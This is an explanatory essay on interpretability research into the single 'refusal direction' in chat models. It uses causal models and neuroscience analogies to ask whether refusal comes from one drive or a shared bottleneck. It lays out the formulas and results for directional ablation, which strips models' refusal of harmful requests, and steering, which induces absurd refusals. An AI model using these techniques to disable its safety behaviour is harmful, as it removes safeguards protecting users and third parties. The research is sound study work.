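# One drive or a shared output bottleneck: what evidence from a single refusal direction can show

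## What is the refusal direction, and what would make it a drive or a bottleneck?

The refusal direction is a pattern in the internal activity of a chat model, a language model trained to hold conversations and follow instructions. Chat models refuse some requests, such as a request to write a blackmail letter. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported finding one direction that controlled this behaviour in each of 13 chat models. Removing it from a model's internal activity largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

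Training may give the model one aversion, say to causing harm, that produces every refusal. The model could also have a dozen unrelated grounds for refusing, all of which act through the same direction.

### Layers, the residual stream and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models at issue here are transformers, a design that turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and revises that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what is there. Each adds its output to the running total:

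x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is this running total, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a shared memory in which different parts of the network store and retrieve information. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers in the stream at a given layer and token are the model's activations there. Because layers only add to the stream, the activation at any depth is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats this as critical for this kind of analysis.

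A direction is a fixed vector of length one in the same space. The projection of an activation x onto a direction r̂, written r̂ᵀx, measures how far x extends along r̂. To calculate it, we multiply the matching entries and add up the products. Real activations have thousands of entries, but in a two-entry example with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10), the projection is 3 + 8 = 11. Many researchers suspect that language models store concepts as directions, with a larger projection where more of the concept is present. Researchers had studied directions for truth, humour and sentiment before Arditi and colleagues studied refusal.

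### Why chat models refuse

After its first round of training, a language model is called a base model, and it only predicts the next token. It may well continue a question with another question, and it does not refuse anything. Refusal is introduced by fine-tuning, a second round of training that turns the model into an assistant.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) set out an early version of the method. People choose between replies, a separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant trains with those predictions as its reward. The preference models learned to favour helpful replies to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. The researchers mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "harmless" meant. One worker might mark a reply down because it was dangerous and another because it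 was insulting, and in both cases the assistant would receive a lower score.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to that work, describes a side effect of the method. The earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable query it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* attributes this behavior, which looks rather like a mood, to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. Reward of this kind applies to the reply, so it leaves open whether the assistant learns one general aversion or many specific ones.

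Developers' rules give many grounds for refusing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, has separate rules on assisting illicit behaviour, private information, creators' rights and confidential instructions. Yet the approved replies in its sample dialogues sound alike. The model apologises and says "I can't" to a user who wants to calculate the explosives for a bomb, one who wants an official's personal phone number, one who wants the full lyrics of a song, and one who tries to find out whether a certain word occurs in the model's hidden instructions. The document was still the company's formal framework for model behaviour in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It is evidence of what the company intends, but OpenAI concedes that its production models do not fully match it. Even with four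 separate written rules, a model could still learn a single aversion to whatever its trainers penalise.

### Three formulas

To find their direction, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and ran each model on both sets. They recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. The difference in means is then

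r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones, both at the same layer and the same token position. The vector r has a length as well as a direction. Dividing it by its length gives the unit vector r̂, the refusal direction.

Subtracting the averages removes whatever the two sets have in common and keeps whatever separates them, without distinguishing one difference from another. Harmful instructions describe dangerous acts, and they are also the instructions that the model is about to refuse, so r may reflect either fact or both. The harmful set also covered a mixture of subjects, including burglary, phishing and cheating in exams. So r is the average of the differences that each kind of request would give separately, weighted by how many of the 128 prompts belong to that kind. If burglary and phishing prompts shifted the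 activations differently, r would blend the two shifts.

Activation addition, also known as steering, pushes activations along the direction:

x′ = x + αr

x is the original activation, x′ is the altered one, and α sets the strength of the push. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses an adjustable α and scales r to length one. Arditi and colleagues added r at its full length, which amounts to α = 1. This moves the average harmless activation, ν, exactly onto the average harmful one, μ, since ν + (μ − ν) = μ. They added r at every token, but only at the layer it came from.

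Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the direction:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The term r̂ᵀx is the projection, a single number. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts that part. In the two-number example the projection was 11, so the formula subtracts 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8), which leaves (−1.6, 1.2). The projection of the result is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0, and the part of x at right angles to r̂ stays the same. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every token and every layer, so that no later layer could write it back in.

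If ablating the direction stops the model from refusing, the direction was necessary for those refusals. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a refusal when nothing in the request calls for one.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The 13 models were open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests in ten categories, from malware and fraud to privacy and disinformation. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In Llama 3 8B, ablation reduced the share of refusals from 95% to 1%. When a second model classified the replies as safe or unsafe, the share of safe replies fell from 97% to 15%. The two measures can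 disagree because a reply may be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, one model under ablation, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, replied that there is none.

To test whether the direction is sufficient for refusal, the researchers added it while the models responded to 100 harmless requests that they would normally answer. The models refused and gave reasons. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and declined to list present continuous verbs because that would be illegal and unethical. The added direction may have given the model something like a sense of danger. But a model that has begun a refusal may simply continue it the way refusals usually go, in which case the reasons would be weak evidence of that.

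With the refusal direction ablated, Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when the prompt asked for that exact sentence, so ablation doesn't prevent refusals merely by blocking stock phrases.

The direction lowers refusal when ablated and causes it when added because Arditi and colleagues selected it for having both effects, which affects what these results can show. Every layer and formatting position has its own difference in means, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidates. They tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each class and kept the one whose ablation lowered refusal the most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts and ablating it hardly changed the response to harmless prompts.

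The final tests used fresh prompts, so the result is not an accident of the selection set, and it is striking that all 13 models had a qualifying candidate. Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract such a direction. But the search would have rejected a direction that carried only the privacy refusals, say, or one that was necessary for refusing but not sufficient. Some of the selected directions also met the criteria by a wider margin than others. On the selection prompts, the average log-odds of refusal after addition, where zero means an even chance, were 7.7 in Llama 3 8B and 0.13 in Llama 3 70B.

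The selection rule also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent little more than the first word of a refusal. The selected layers ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model (Llama 2 70B) to a little over three quarters (Qwen 72B). If the direction is a control point for output, that point can be well before the final layers.

Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models. Later work has complicated it even for open models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises evidence that families of directions control refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in models that reason in writing before they answer, the written reasoning carries part of the refusal.

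### What a drive would do and what a bottleneck would do

A drive is an internal state that responds to many situations and pushes many kinds of behaviour towards one end. If a chat model had a drive to prevent harm, refusal would be only one of the drive's effects. The drive would also strengthen when a user mentions a smell of gas in the kitchen, making the model more likely to give a warning. It would make the model more likely to recommend the safer of two plans and to add a caution to an answer. Weakening the drive should weaken all of these effects, including those that don't involve refusal.

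An output bottleneck is an internal variable through which several causes must act to produce one kind of response. Removing it would stop refusals, whatever the reason for them, but leave the gas warning, the safer plan and the caution unchanged.

The "declined" message on a shop's card terminal is a shared output bottleneck. It appears when the account is empty, when the card has expired or when the bank suspects fraud, and the checks behind it may have nothing else in common. If an engineer blocked the decline signal, every payment would go through, and if they forced it on, the terminal would turn away even a customer with plenty of money. Neither test would show whether the bank runs three separate checks or calculates a single risk score.

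Two hypotheses about refusal correspond to those two ways of running the bank. In the single-goal model, one motivational variable causes all the refusals, while in the convergent-upstream model, several separate motivational sources feed one shared control point. A source here is an upstream internal variable that contributes its own push towards refusal, as the expiry check does at the bank. Under either hypothesis, we would expect what Arditi and colleagues saw under ablation and addition.

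Arditi and colleagues' paper contains a little evidence about behaviour other than refusal. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the kind that models refuse. This narrow effect fits a bottleneck slightly better than a drive, but the evidence is weak because a drive to prevent harm would have little influence on how a model solves a school mathematics problem. A better test would be whether removing the direction changes the warnings models give or the plans they choose.

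A bottleneck could arise without anyone designing one, because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. Its projection onto r̂ at a given layer is therefore also a sum, with one term for each earlier component. According to *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), an intervention at the input of layer l, counting layers from zero, intercepts the output of 2l + 1 components: the initial embedding and two blocks for each earlier layer. For Llama 3 8B, where the chosen layer was 12, that is 25 components. The paper also found that steering only some of the components' outputs reproduces the effect. The number of components does not establish how many motives contribute to the projection, because one motive could be spread over several components or share a component with another.

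A source also differs from recognition, in which the model internally registers that a request has some property, such as being harmful, apart from any push to act on it. A model might register that a request concerns explosives and do nothing about it. Base models seem to do roughly this. Arditi and colleagues looked at the base versions of four of their chat models, which do not refuse, and found that harmful prompts already produced activations that lined up with the refusal direction, while harmless prompts did not. They concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing representation. At least before fine-tuning, then, the direction must have reflected something other than a decision to refuse, and Arditi and colleagues allow that in chat models too it could stand for "harm" or "danger". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural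 networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what can be concluded from the mere presence of information in a network.

Researchers looking for separate sources of refusal need to split activations into components. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of components called features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that there are many more features than entries in the activation, but training allows only a few to contribute to each reconstruction. Researchers interpret a feature by finding the inputs that activate it most or by altering it and observing what the model does. A feature that responds to requests for private data would be evidence that the model recognizes them, but it would count as a source of refusal only if it also changed how strongly the model refuses.

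## What does it show that one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal?

Arditi and colleagues call the refusal direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", which fits their ablation and addition results. Those results don't show that the direction is the whole explanation of refusal, though the phrase can suggest it. We can see why by writing the single-goal and convergent-upstream hypotheses as small causal models with numbers in them.

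### Two causal models with the same results

A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from its causes. Suppose a chat model can register three concerns about a request: that it asks for dangerous content, that it would expose someone's private data, and that it asks for the system prompt (the instructions an operator places before the conversation). The variables D, P and S stand for these concerns, and each is 1 when its concern is present and 0 when it is absent.

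Both causal models contain a variable z, the projection of the activation onto the refusal direction, and both turn it into a probability in the same way:

probability of refusal = σ(z − 2)

The logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when u is 0, so the chat model is equally likely to refuse or comply when z is 2. The threshold of 2 and the other numbers below are arbitrary.

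In the single-goal model, any concern raises one goal variable, g, to 4:

g = 4 if D, P or S is 1, and 0 otherwise

z = g

In the convergent-upstream model, each concern has its own source, and the sources add up at the bottleneck:

danger source = 4D, privacy source = 4P, disclosure source = 4S

z = danger source + privacy source + disclosure source

A request for a stranger's home address raises only the privacy concern. In the single-goal model, g is 4, so z is 4. In the convergent-upstream model, the privacy source is 4 and the others are 0, so z is again 4. Both models give a refusal probability of σ(2), or 0.88. Directional ablation sets z to 0, which lowers the probability to σ(−2), or 0.12, in both. For a harmless request, z starts at 0 and the refusal probability is 0.12. Adding 4 to z raises it to 0.88 in both models.

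The agreement doesn't depend on the choice of numbers. When an experimenter sets a variable, its usual causes no longer affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and represents an intervention by deleting every arrow that points into the variable. After ablation, no arrows lead into z. The two causal models differ only in what comes before z, and the step from z to refusal is the same in both. Activation addition leaves the arrows in place, but a harmless request raises no concern, so z is just the added 4.

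Repeating both interventions on another thousand prompts would not separate the hypotheses either. Researchers would be surer that z controls refusal, but they would learn nothing about what controls z. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a set of hypotheses like this an equivalence class, meaning that a researcher's interactions with the system so far cannot distinguish them. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. For refusal, the equivalent test would be an intervention upstream of z.

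### Turning off a single source

In the convergent-upstream model, researchers could set only the privacy source to 0. The chat model would then give out the stranger's address most of the time but would still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The single-goal model has only one source, g, and setting it to 0 would make every kind of refusal unlikely.

| Intervention | Request for private data | Request for dangerous content | Request for the system prompt |
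|---|---|---|---|
| None (both models) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| z set to 0 (both models) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Goal set to 0 (single-goal model) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Privacy source set to 0 (convergent-upstream model) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A selective loss of privacy refusals is not enough to establish a separate source, because the single-goal model would show the same loss if researchers had interfered with P itself, the recognition that a request involves private data. Nothing would then raise g for the address request, while bomb requests would raise it as usual. The refusal probabilities would be 0.12, 0.88 and 0.88, as in the last row of the table. To establish a separate source, researchers would also have to show that the chat model still registered the request as a privacy matter. Even then, a defender of the single-goal model could say that the intervention had cut the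 link between recognition and goal. If three concerns each have their own link into one variable, its other effects are what make it a goal and not just the place where three inputs meet.

Requests that raise two concerns at once, such as asking for a stranger's address in order to send them a letter bomb, distinguish the two models only under an assumption that defenders of either model could drop. In the single-goal model, z stays at 4 and the refusal probability at 0.88, while in the convergent-upstream model z rises to 8 and the probability to 0.998. But a single goal could grow stronger as more concerns apply, and a bottleneck could have a ceiling.

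An experiment that used the letter-bomb request could also miss a real source. Turning off the privacy source in the convergent-upstream model lowers z from 8 to 4, but the chat model still refuses 88% of the time. A researcher who tested only requests like this might well conclude that the privacy source does nothing.

### How many sources, and how many kinds of behaviour?

The phrase "one drive" runs together two questions. One is how many sources lie upstream of the refusal direction. The other is how many kinds of behaviour lie downstream of it. The answers can vary independently, which gives four arrangements:

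| | Only refusal downstream | Many kinds of behaviour downstream |
|---|---|---|
| One source upstream | Single-source response control | Unitary drive |
| Several sources upstream | Final common path | Common evaluative hub |

When people say that a chat model "wants" to avoid harm, they usually have a unitary drive in mind. On this view, a single aversion causes the model's refusals, its warnings and its choice of plans.

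In a common evaluative hub, separate concerns about danger, privacy and confidentiality all raise one general variable, something like "this is bad", which then influences many kinds of behaviour. Similarly, rent, wages and fuel all add to a firm's total costs, which then affect its prices, hiring and investment.

Single-source response control is closer to a habit than to a goal. Training might have taught the chat model to refuse when it detects one property of a request, perhaps that trainers tend to penalise compliance with such requests. That property would not affect the model's warnings or plans.

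A final common path has several sources and one kind of output. The term comes from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who used it for the motor neurons through which every influence on a muscle must act. The sources may also have other effects by other routes. For example, a privacy source might also lead the chat model to suggest that a user black out an account number before posting a letter online. Ablating z would leave that suggestion in place, but removing the privacy source would not.

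The single-goal model covers both arrangements with one source, and the convergent-upstream model covers both with several. If researchers measure only refusal, neither ablation nor addition can distinguish the four arrangements. The causal models above show why these interventions can't determine whether there is one source or several. To find out whether z also controls other responses, researchers have to measure one of those responses. Suppose a user mentions a smell of gas and the chat model warns them with probability 0.88. If the warning depends on z in the same way as refusal does, setting z to 0 reduces that probability to 0.12, and the arrangement is a unitary drive or a common evaluative hub. If the warning depends on some other variable, the probability stays at 0.88, and the arrangement is single-source response control or a final common path.

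### What the two results establish

Neuroscientists also disagree about the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) argue that the field misapplies a term from formal logic. According to The Transmitter, they prefer "indispensable and inducing". Anderson and Sternberg (2019) reply to the proposal to abandon the phrase in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*. For refusal, the choice of term matters less than how much people infer from it.

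The ablation result shows that, for the prompts tested, whatever feature of a harmful request leads to refusal depends on this direction to have that effect. This is a substantial finding. If danger and privacy had led to refusal by routes with no direction in common, ablating any one direction would have left many of the refusals in place. The addition result shows that adding the direction can produce a refusal even when the request gives no reason for one.

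Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their worked example of what such evidence can support. They say an experiment that manipulates activations supports the claim that intervening at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of neural networks, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how readers interpret common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" (the latter appears in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper), because Joshi and colleagues had to decide for themselves what level of evidence each verb implies.

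On necessity, they may be asking for more than the case requires. They treat it as a counterfactual claim that, for a particular prompt, the output would have been different without the component. Such claims are hard to check in medicine because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. But a language model can run twice on the same prompt, once with the direction and once without. Arditi and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison. Necessity in this modest sense seems well supported for the prompts they tested.

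### Necessary does not mean exclusive

Something can be necessary without being the only thing that matters. For example, a car needs both fuel and a working battery to start. Similarly, in the convergent-upstream model, setting either the privacy source or z to 0 makes refusal of the home-address request unlikely, so both are necessary for that refusal. A researcher who found one of them first could truthfully report that refusal of such requests depends on it.

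Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found something like this in real chat models, as reported in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started from a random direction, rather than comparing averages over harmful and harmless prompts, and adjusted it step by step until ablating it suppressed refusal, adding it caused refusal, and ablating it hardly changed the replies to harmless prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions, called cones, spanning up to five perpendicular dimensions. The effect became less reliable as the number of dimensions increased, particularly in smaller models.

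Two directions at right angles might still interfere with the same process. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that met a stricter condition, where ablating one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer, and they found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together weakened refusal further, and ablating four or more weakened it more than ablating the original difference-in-means direction did. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. This is evidence against reading "a single direction" literally, but weaker evidence about motives, because one goal could act through several mechanisms. The researchers also point out that they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

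*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from another method. In two small chat models, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more dimensions gained almost nothing. But different statistical procedures found distinct directions that controlled these refusals about equally well. So one direction can be enough to control refusal without being the only one that can.

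### Both results depend on the conditions

The same paper shows how much the claim that a direction is "necessary for refusal" depends on the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues instructed the chat models to refuse every request, and the models then declined even to compare nuclear fission with fusion. Ablating the directions that had controlled safety refusals did little to stop these instructed refusals, so refusal can evidently happen largely without those directions, at least in the two models they tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a weaker effect of the same kind with ordinary prompts. After ablation of a safety direction, the chat model still refused requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

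We can add this to the causal models by letting an instruction contribute to refusal without passing through z. The probability of refusal becomes σ(z + i − 2), where i is 4 when the prompt contains the instruction and 0 otherwise. With the instruction, the probability of refusal is still 0.88 when z is set to 0. Arditi and colleagues' prompts contained no instruction like this, so i was always 0 and z looked necessary. If the refusal direction is a bottleneck, it is probably a bottleneck for safety refusals and not for everything we would call a refusal.

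In Arditi and colleagues' own tests, the effect of removing the refusal direction also depended on what else was in the context. They removed the direction from Llama 2 7B and gave the model 159 harmful requests. It produced harmful content for 79.9% of them without its default system prompt, but for only 22.6% with it. In Qwen 7B the system prompt made little difference. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording doesn't fully explain the gap, and the two model families may respond to system prompts differently.

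Sufficiency has the same limitation. In the causal models, adding 4 to z produces refusal because a harmless request starts at 0 and the threshold is 2. If another part of the context pushes towards compliance and contributes −4, the refusal probability after the addition is σ(4 − 4 − 2), or 0.12. The direction no longer looks sufficient, although it hasn't changed. A claim of sufficiency always depends on the other conditions in place, which here include the chat format, the size of the addition and the kind of harmless request.

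*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, a neuroscience review, describes a case in which tests of necessity and sufficiency disagree. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories, yet it can be sufficient for retrieval. Researchers who planned experiments from those studies alone might never have discovered this. The review recommends treating a negative result as showing that a region is dispensable under a defined set of conditions, which seems equally sensible for a direction in a language model.

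### Ablation at every layer does not locate the control point

In a bottleneck, several causes meet at some point in the processing. Arditi and colleagues identified a direction at one particular layer, but they ablated it at every layer and every token. The loss of refusal could have come from any of those places, or from several, so we can't conclude that the causes meet at the layer where they identified the direction.

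Ablating one direction at every layer could stop several kinds of refusal even if they don't all pass through a single variable. In the same way, jamming one radio frequency across a country would silence every station that uses it, even if the stations share no studio, staff or transmitter. In a model, a danger signal might use the refusal direction at layer 10 and a privacy signal might use it at layer 16, with different later components responding to each. Ablation at every layer would stop both kinds of refusal. This arrangement may not be likely, but the ablation result can't exclude it.

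Ablation can also have its effect through some other direction. At the layer where it happens, ablating a direction v leaves the projection onto any perpendicular direction r exactly as it was:

rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx when rᵀv = 0

Later layers do not preserve this separation, because they are nonlinear and can turn a change along v into a change along r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with a refusal direction they found perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. On 128 harmful instructions, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. So if ablating r̂ stops refusal, the control point could be r̂ itself or something later in the model that normally depends on r̂.

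Activation addition gives a little more information about location. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at only one layer, so whatever converts the direction into a refusal must be able to act at that layer or later. But the direction may still not be the last step. If it stood for "this request is harmful", adding it would make the model wrongly register the request as harmful, and that could activate a later goal, which could cause the refusal.

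Arditi and colleagues also measured how much each component of Qwen 1.8B contributes to the projection onto r̂ at the last token. The eight attention heads (the separate units within attention blocks) with the largest contributions mostly attend to the user's instruction. These heads could each carry a different concern, or they could all carry the same one. Arditi and colleagues ranked them on harmful instructions as a whole. Ranking them separately by subject, such as privacy requests and weapons requests, would have given more evidence about whether the direction has several sources.

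### The case for a single goal

The single-goal model could still be right, and there are good reasons to start from it. It explains the ablation and addition results with one motivational variable, while its rival needs three, and more as the list of concerns grows. The training also looks unified, because in the early method described in Section 1, a preference model gives each reply one score, and the chat model learns to refuse because refusing raised that score. An efficient learner might pick up one general rule, "avoid harm", and apply it to new cases. In base models, harmful prompts already line up with the refusal direction before any safety training, which gives such a rule something to build on.

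*Snipping or Editing?* discusses a parsimony argument that the philosopher Elliott Sober analysed in the debate over whether chimpanzees read minds. On one hypothesis, a subordinate chimpanzee forms beliefs about a dominant one's behaviour, then beliefs about its mind, and then acts. On the other, it acts on its beliefs about the behaviour alone. The second hypothesis is simpler because it leaves out an intervening variable, the beliefs about the dominant chimpanzee's mind. The principle behind it is a "razor of silence", which allows us to leave unmentioned whatever we don't need to explain the behaviour.

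If we apply that razor to refusal, it also removes the single goal. The ablation and addition results require neither three sources nor a goal. We could delete g, let D, P and S act on z directly, and get the same numbers. That leaves only the claim that z controls refusal, which both sides accept. The single-goal model also denies that separate sources exist, which is a stronger claim than leaving the question open.

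The argument from training is stronger because it rests on something we know about how these systems are made, but a single criterion need not produce a single motive. Natural selection has roughly one criterion, reproductive success, and it gave animals hunger, thirst and fear, which respond to different situations and can fail separately. Safety training also starts from a base model that must already distinguish explosives from home addresses to predict text about them. Training could raise the score by linking each of these recognitions directly to refusal, or by linking them all to a goal that is then linked to refusal. The route through a goal needs no fewer links, but it would extend more easily to harms that never came up in training, so a chat model's behaviour on new kinds of harm could be evidence for it.

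Even if parsimony decided the question, it would not establish a drive. Among hypotheses that include a source, single-source response control is the simplest explanation of evidence about refusal alone. A unitary drive adds a claim about warnings, plans and other behaviour that the two interventions did not test. If ablating the direction also weakened those behaviours, a drive would be the simpler explanation, because it would account for them all with one variable, while single-source response control would need more.

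## What did neuroscience learn from final common paths?

Charles Sherrington set out the idea of a final common path in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906). In dogs whose spinal cords he had severed from the brain, tickling the flank made a hind leg scratch, and a painful stimulus to the foot made the same leg pull back. These reflexes begin in different sense organs, but both need the motor neurons that run from the spinal cord to the leg's muscles. The nervous system has no other way to make those muscles contract, so the leg either scratches or withdraws.

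Motor neurons pass the tests that Arditi and colleagues applied to the refusal direction. When polio destroys them, the muscles they supply stop moving, and stimulating them makes those muscles contract. But motor neurons are not the dog's reason for scratching, and a patient paralysed by polio may want to walk as much as before.

Physiologists avoid this mistake because they have traced the motor neurons to the muscles at one end and to many separate inputs at the other. Someone who knew only the effects of destroying or stimulating these neurons could not tell whether they were an output path or a "scratching drive". Research on the refusal direction began with interventions, and what feeds into the direction is still an open question.

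### Command neurons

Some cells upstream of the motor neurons can set off a whole coordinated act. In 1964 Wiersma and Ikeda described some that make a crayfish beat its swimmerets, the small paddles under its abdomen. Biologists came to call such cells command neurons, and soon used the name for almost any neuron that produced behaviour when an experimenter stimulated it.

Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, objected that this usage ignored what the neuron does in ordinary life. Their doubts came from a giant cell in the sea slug *Aplysia*, as they recalled in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990). The cell had extensive connections and looked like an ideal command neuron, but stimulating it never produced any behaviour and only altered activity that other neurons had already started. Meanwhile, other researchers were calling the corresponding cells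 in related species command neurons.

Kupfermann and Weiss proposed that a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour, and they described three tests. Researchers first record how the neuron responds during the natural stimulus and the behaviour. They then remove the neuron and check that the stimulus no longer triggers the behaviour. Finally, they fire the neuron in its normal pattern and check that the complete behaviour follows. If no single neuron passes these tests but a group does, Kupfermann and Weiss call the group a command system.

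The requirement of a normal pattern is stricter than any test in the 2024 refusal experiments. Arditi and colleagues took their vector from the formatting tokens after the request but added it at every token, including those in the request. A closer equivalent would be to record how the projection onto that vector changes from token to token in a harmful request and reproduce that pattern in a harmless one.

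Very few neurons have met the criteria. Yoshihara and Yoshihara count three, one each in a lobster, *Aplysia* and a fruit fly, according to the blogger Neurocritic in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*. The Mauthner cell, a large neuron that triggers a fast escape in fish, is a well-known candidate, but Eaton, Lavender and Wieland (1982) reported that goldfish with lesions of this cell start the same kind of escape by other pathways. Anderson and Sternberg raise a problem even for a single pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies. Activating one neuron might be enough to start feeding, while preventing it might require silencing both. Neither neuron would then be necessary by itself.

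The criteria concern the start of a behaviour, so a neuron that met all of them for a crayfish's escape would be what launches the escape. It would still not be a motive, and several kinds of danger might act through it. Kupfermann and Weiss themselves worried that labelling a neuron this way could hinder the search for the complex causes of behaviour.

### The electrode that seemed to make rats hungry

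The lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, was a harder case than the motor neurons because stimulating it produced something that looked much like motivation. Well-fed rats began to eat when researchers passed a current through an electrode there. *Organization of Eating and Drinking Sites in the Lateral Hypothalamus* (Wise, 1968) points out that the behaviour was also flexible. It appeared only when a suitable object was present, and rats would press a lever that had earlier brought them food. *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat* (Chisholm, 1971) describes an experiment by the psychologist Neal Miller in which rats that were full but mildly thirsty left a drinking tube to carry out a learned food-seeking response. Many psychologists concluded that the current evoked hunger. Their evidence for a drive was better than the evidence from adding the refusal direction, because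 they had observed more than one kind of response.

In *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968), Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski gave each rat food, water and wooden wedges to gnaw. According to Wise, they raised the current until it reliably produced eating, drinking or gnawing, then kept it there. If the rat ate, they took away the food and continued the stimulation overnight with only the water and the wood. Chisholm gives the laboratory's night schedule as 30 seconds of stimulation every five minutes for 12 hours, or 144 bouts a night.

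After a few nights, the same current through the same electrode made the animal drink or gnaw instead of eating. When the researchers put the food back, the new behaviour was about as likely as the old one. Chisholm writes that such a switch was always possible, but the study's abstract says only that the animal "may exhibit" another behaviour as consistent as the first.

This was a problem for the claim that the electrode evoked hunger, because a hungry rat should not keep chewing wood once its food is back. The same laboratory later found also that rats that were short of food, and ate during and between bouts of stimulation, were as likely to become drinkers as eaters. Stimulation also produced tail preening and food shuffling, and Chisholm remarks that explaining each behaviour by its own drive would require drives for these too. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski argued in *Reexamination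 of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* (1970) that the hypothalamus is much less anatomically specialised than people assumed, and that the states produced by stimulation differ from natural hunger and thirst.

*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every animal that ate under stimulation would also work at a high rate to stimulate itself. This was another puzzle. If the current produced hunger, and hunger is an unpleasant state that animals try to end, it is hard to see why they would seek it out. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes how psychologists largely replaced drives of this kind with incentives, in which a motivational state makes things such as food more attractive. But the current did not simply make food taste better, since Berridge and Valenstein found that stimulated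 rats ate more than four times as much without showing more of the facial reactions that go with pleasant tastes.

The switch also does not establish that one general system lay behind the various behaviours and that experience determined which of them it produced, as Valenstein's group proposed. Wise measured the current needed for each behaviour and found that almost every site that could produce eating or drinking could produce both. The two thresholds were often far apart at first, but they fell over the first few days and ended up nearly equal. Suppose eating initially needs 20 units of current and drinking needs 30, and both thresholds later fall to 15. An experimenter who fixes the current at 22 will see only eating in the first test and either behaviour in a later one. In this example, the rat has two separate systems throughout, and the electrode reaches both.

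Other evidence favours separate systems over a single undifferentiated urge. In *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, Devor, Wise and colleagues studied 17 rats that both ate and drank under stimulation. Giving them food inhibited eating but not drinking, and giving them water did the reverse.

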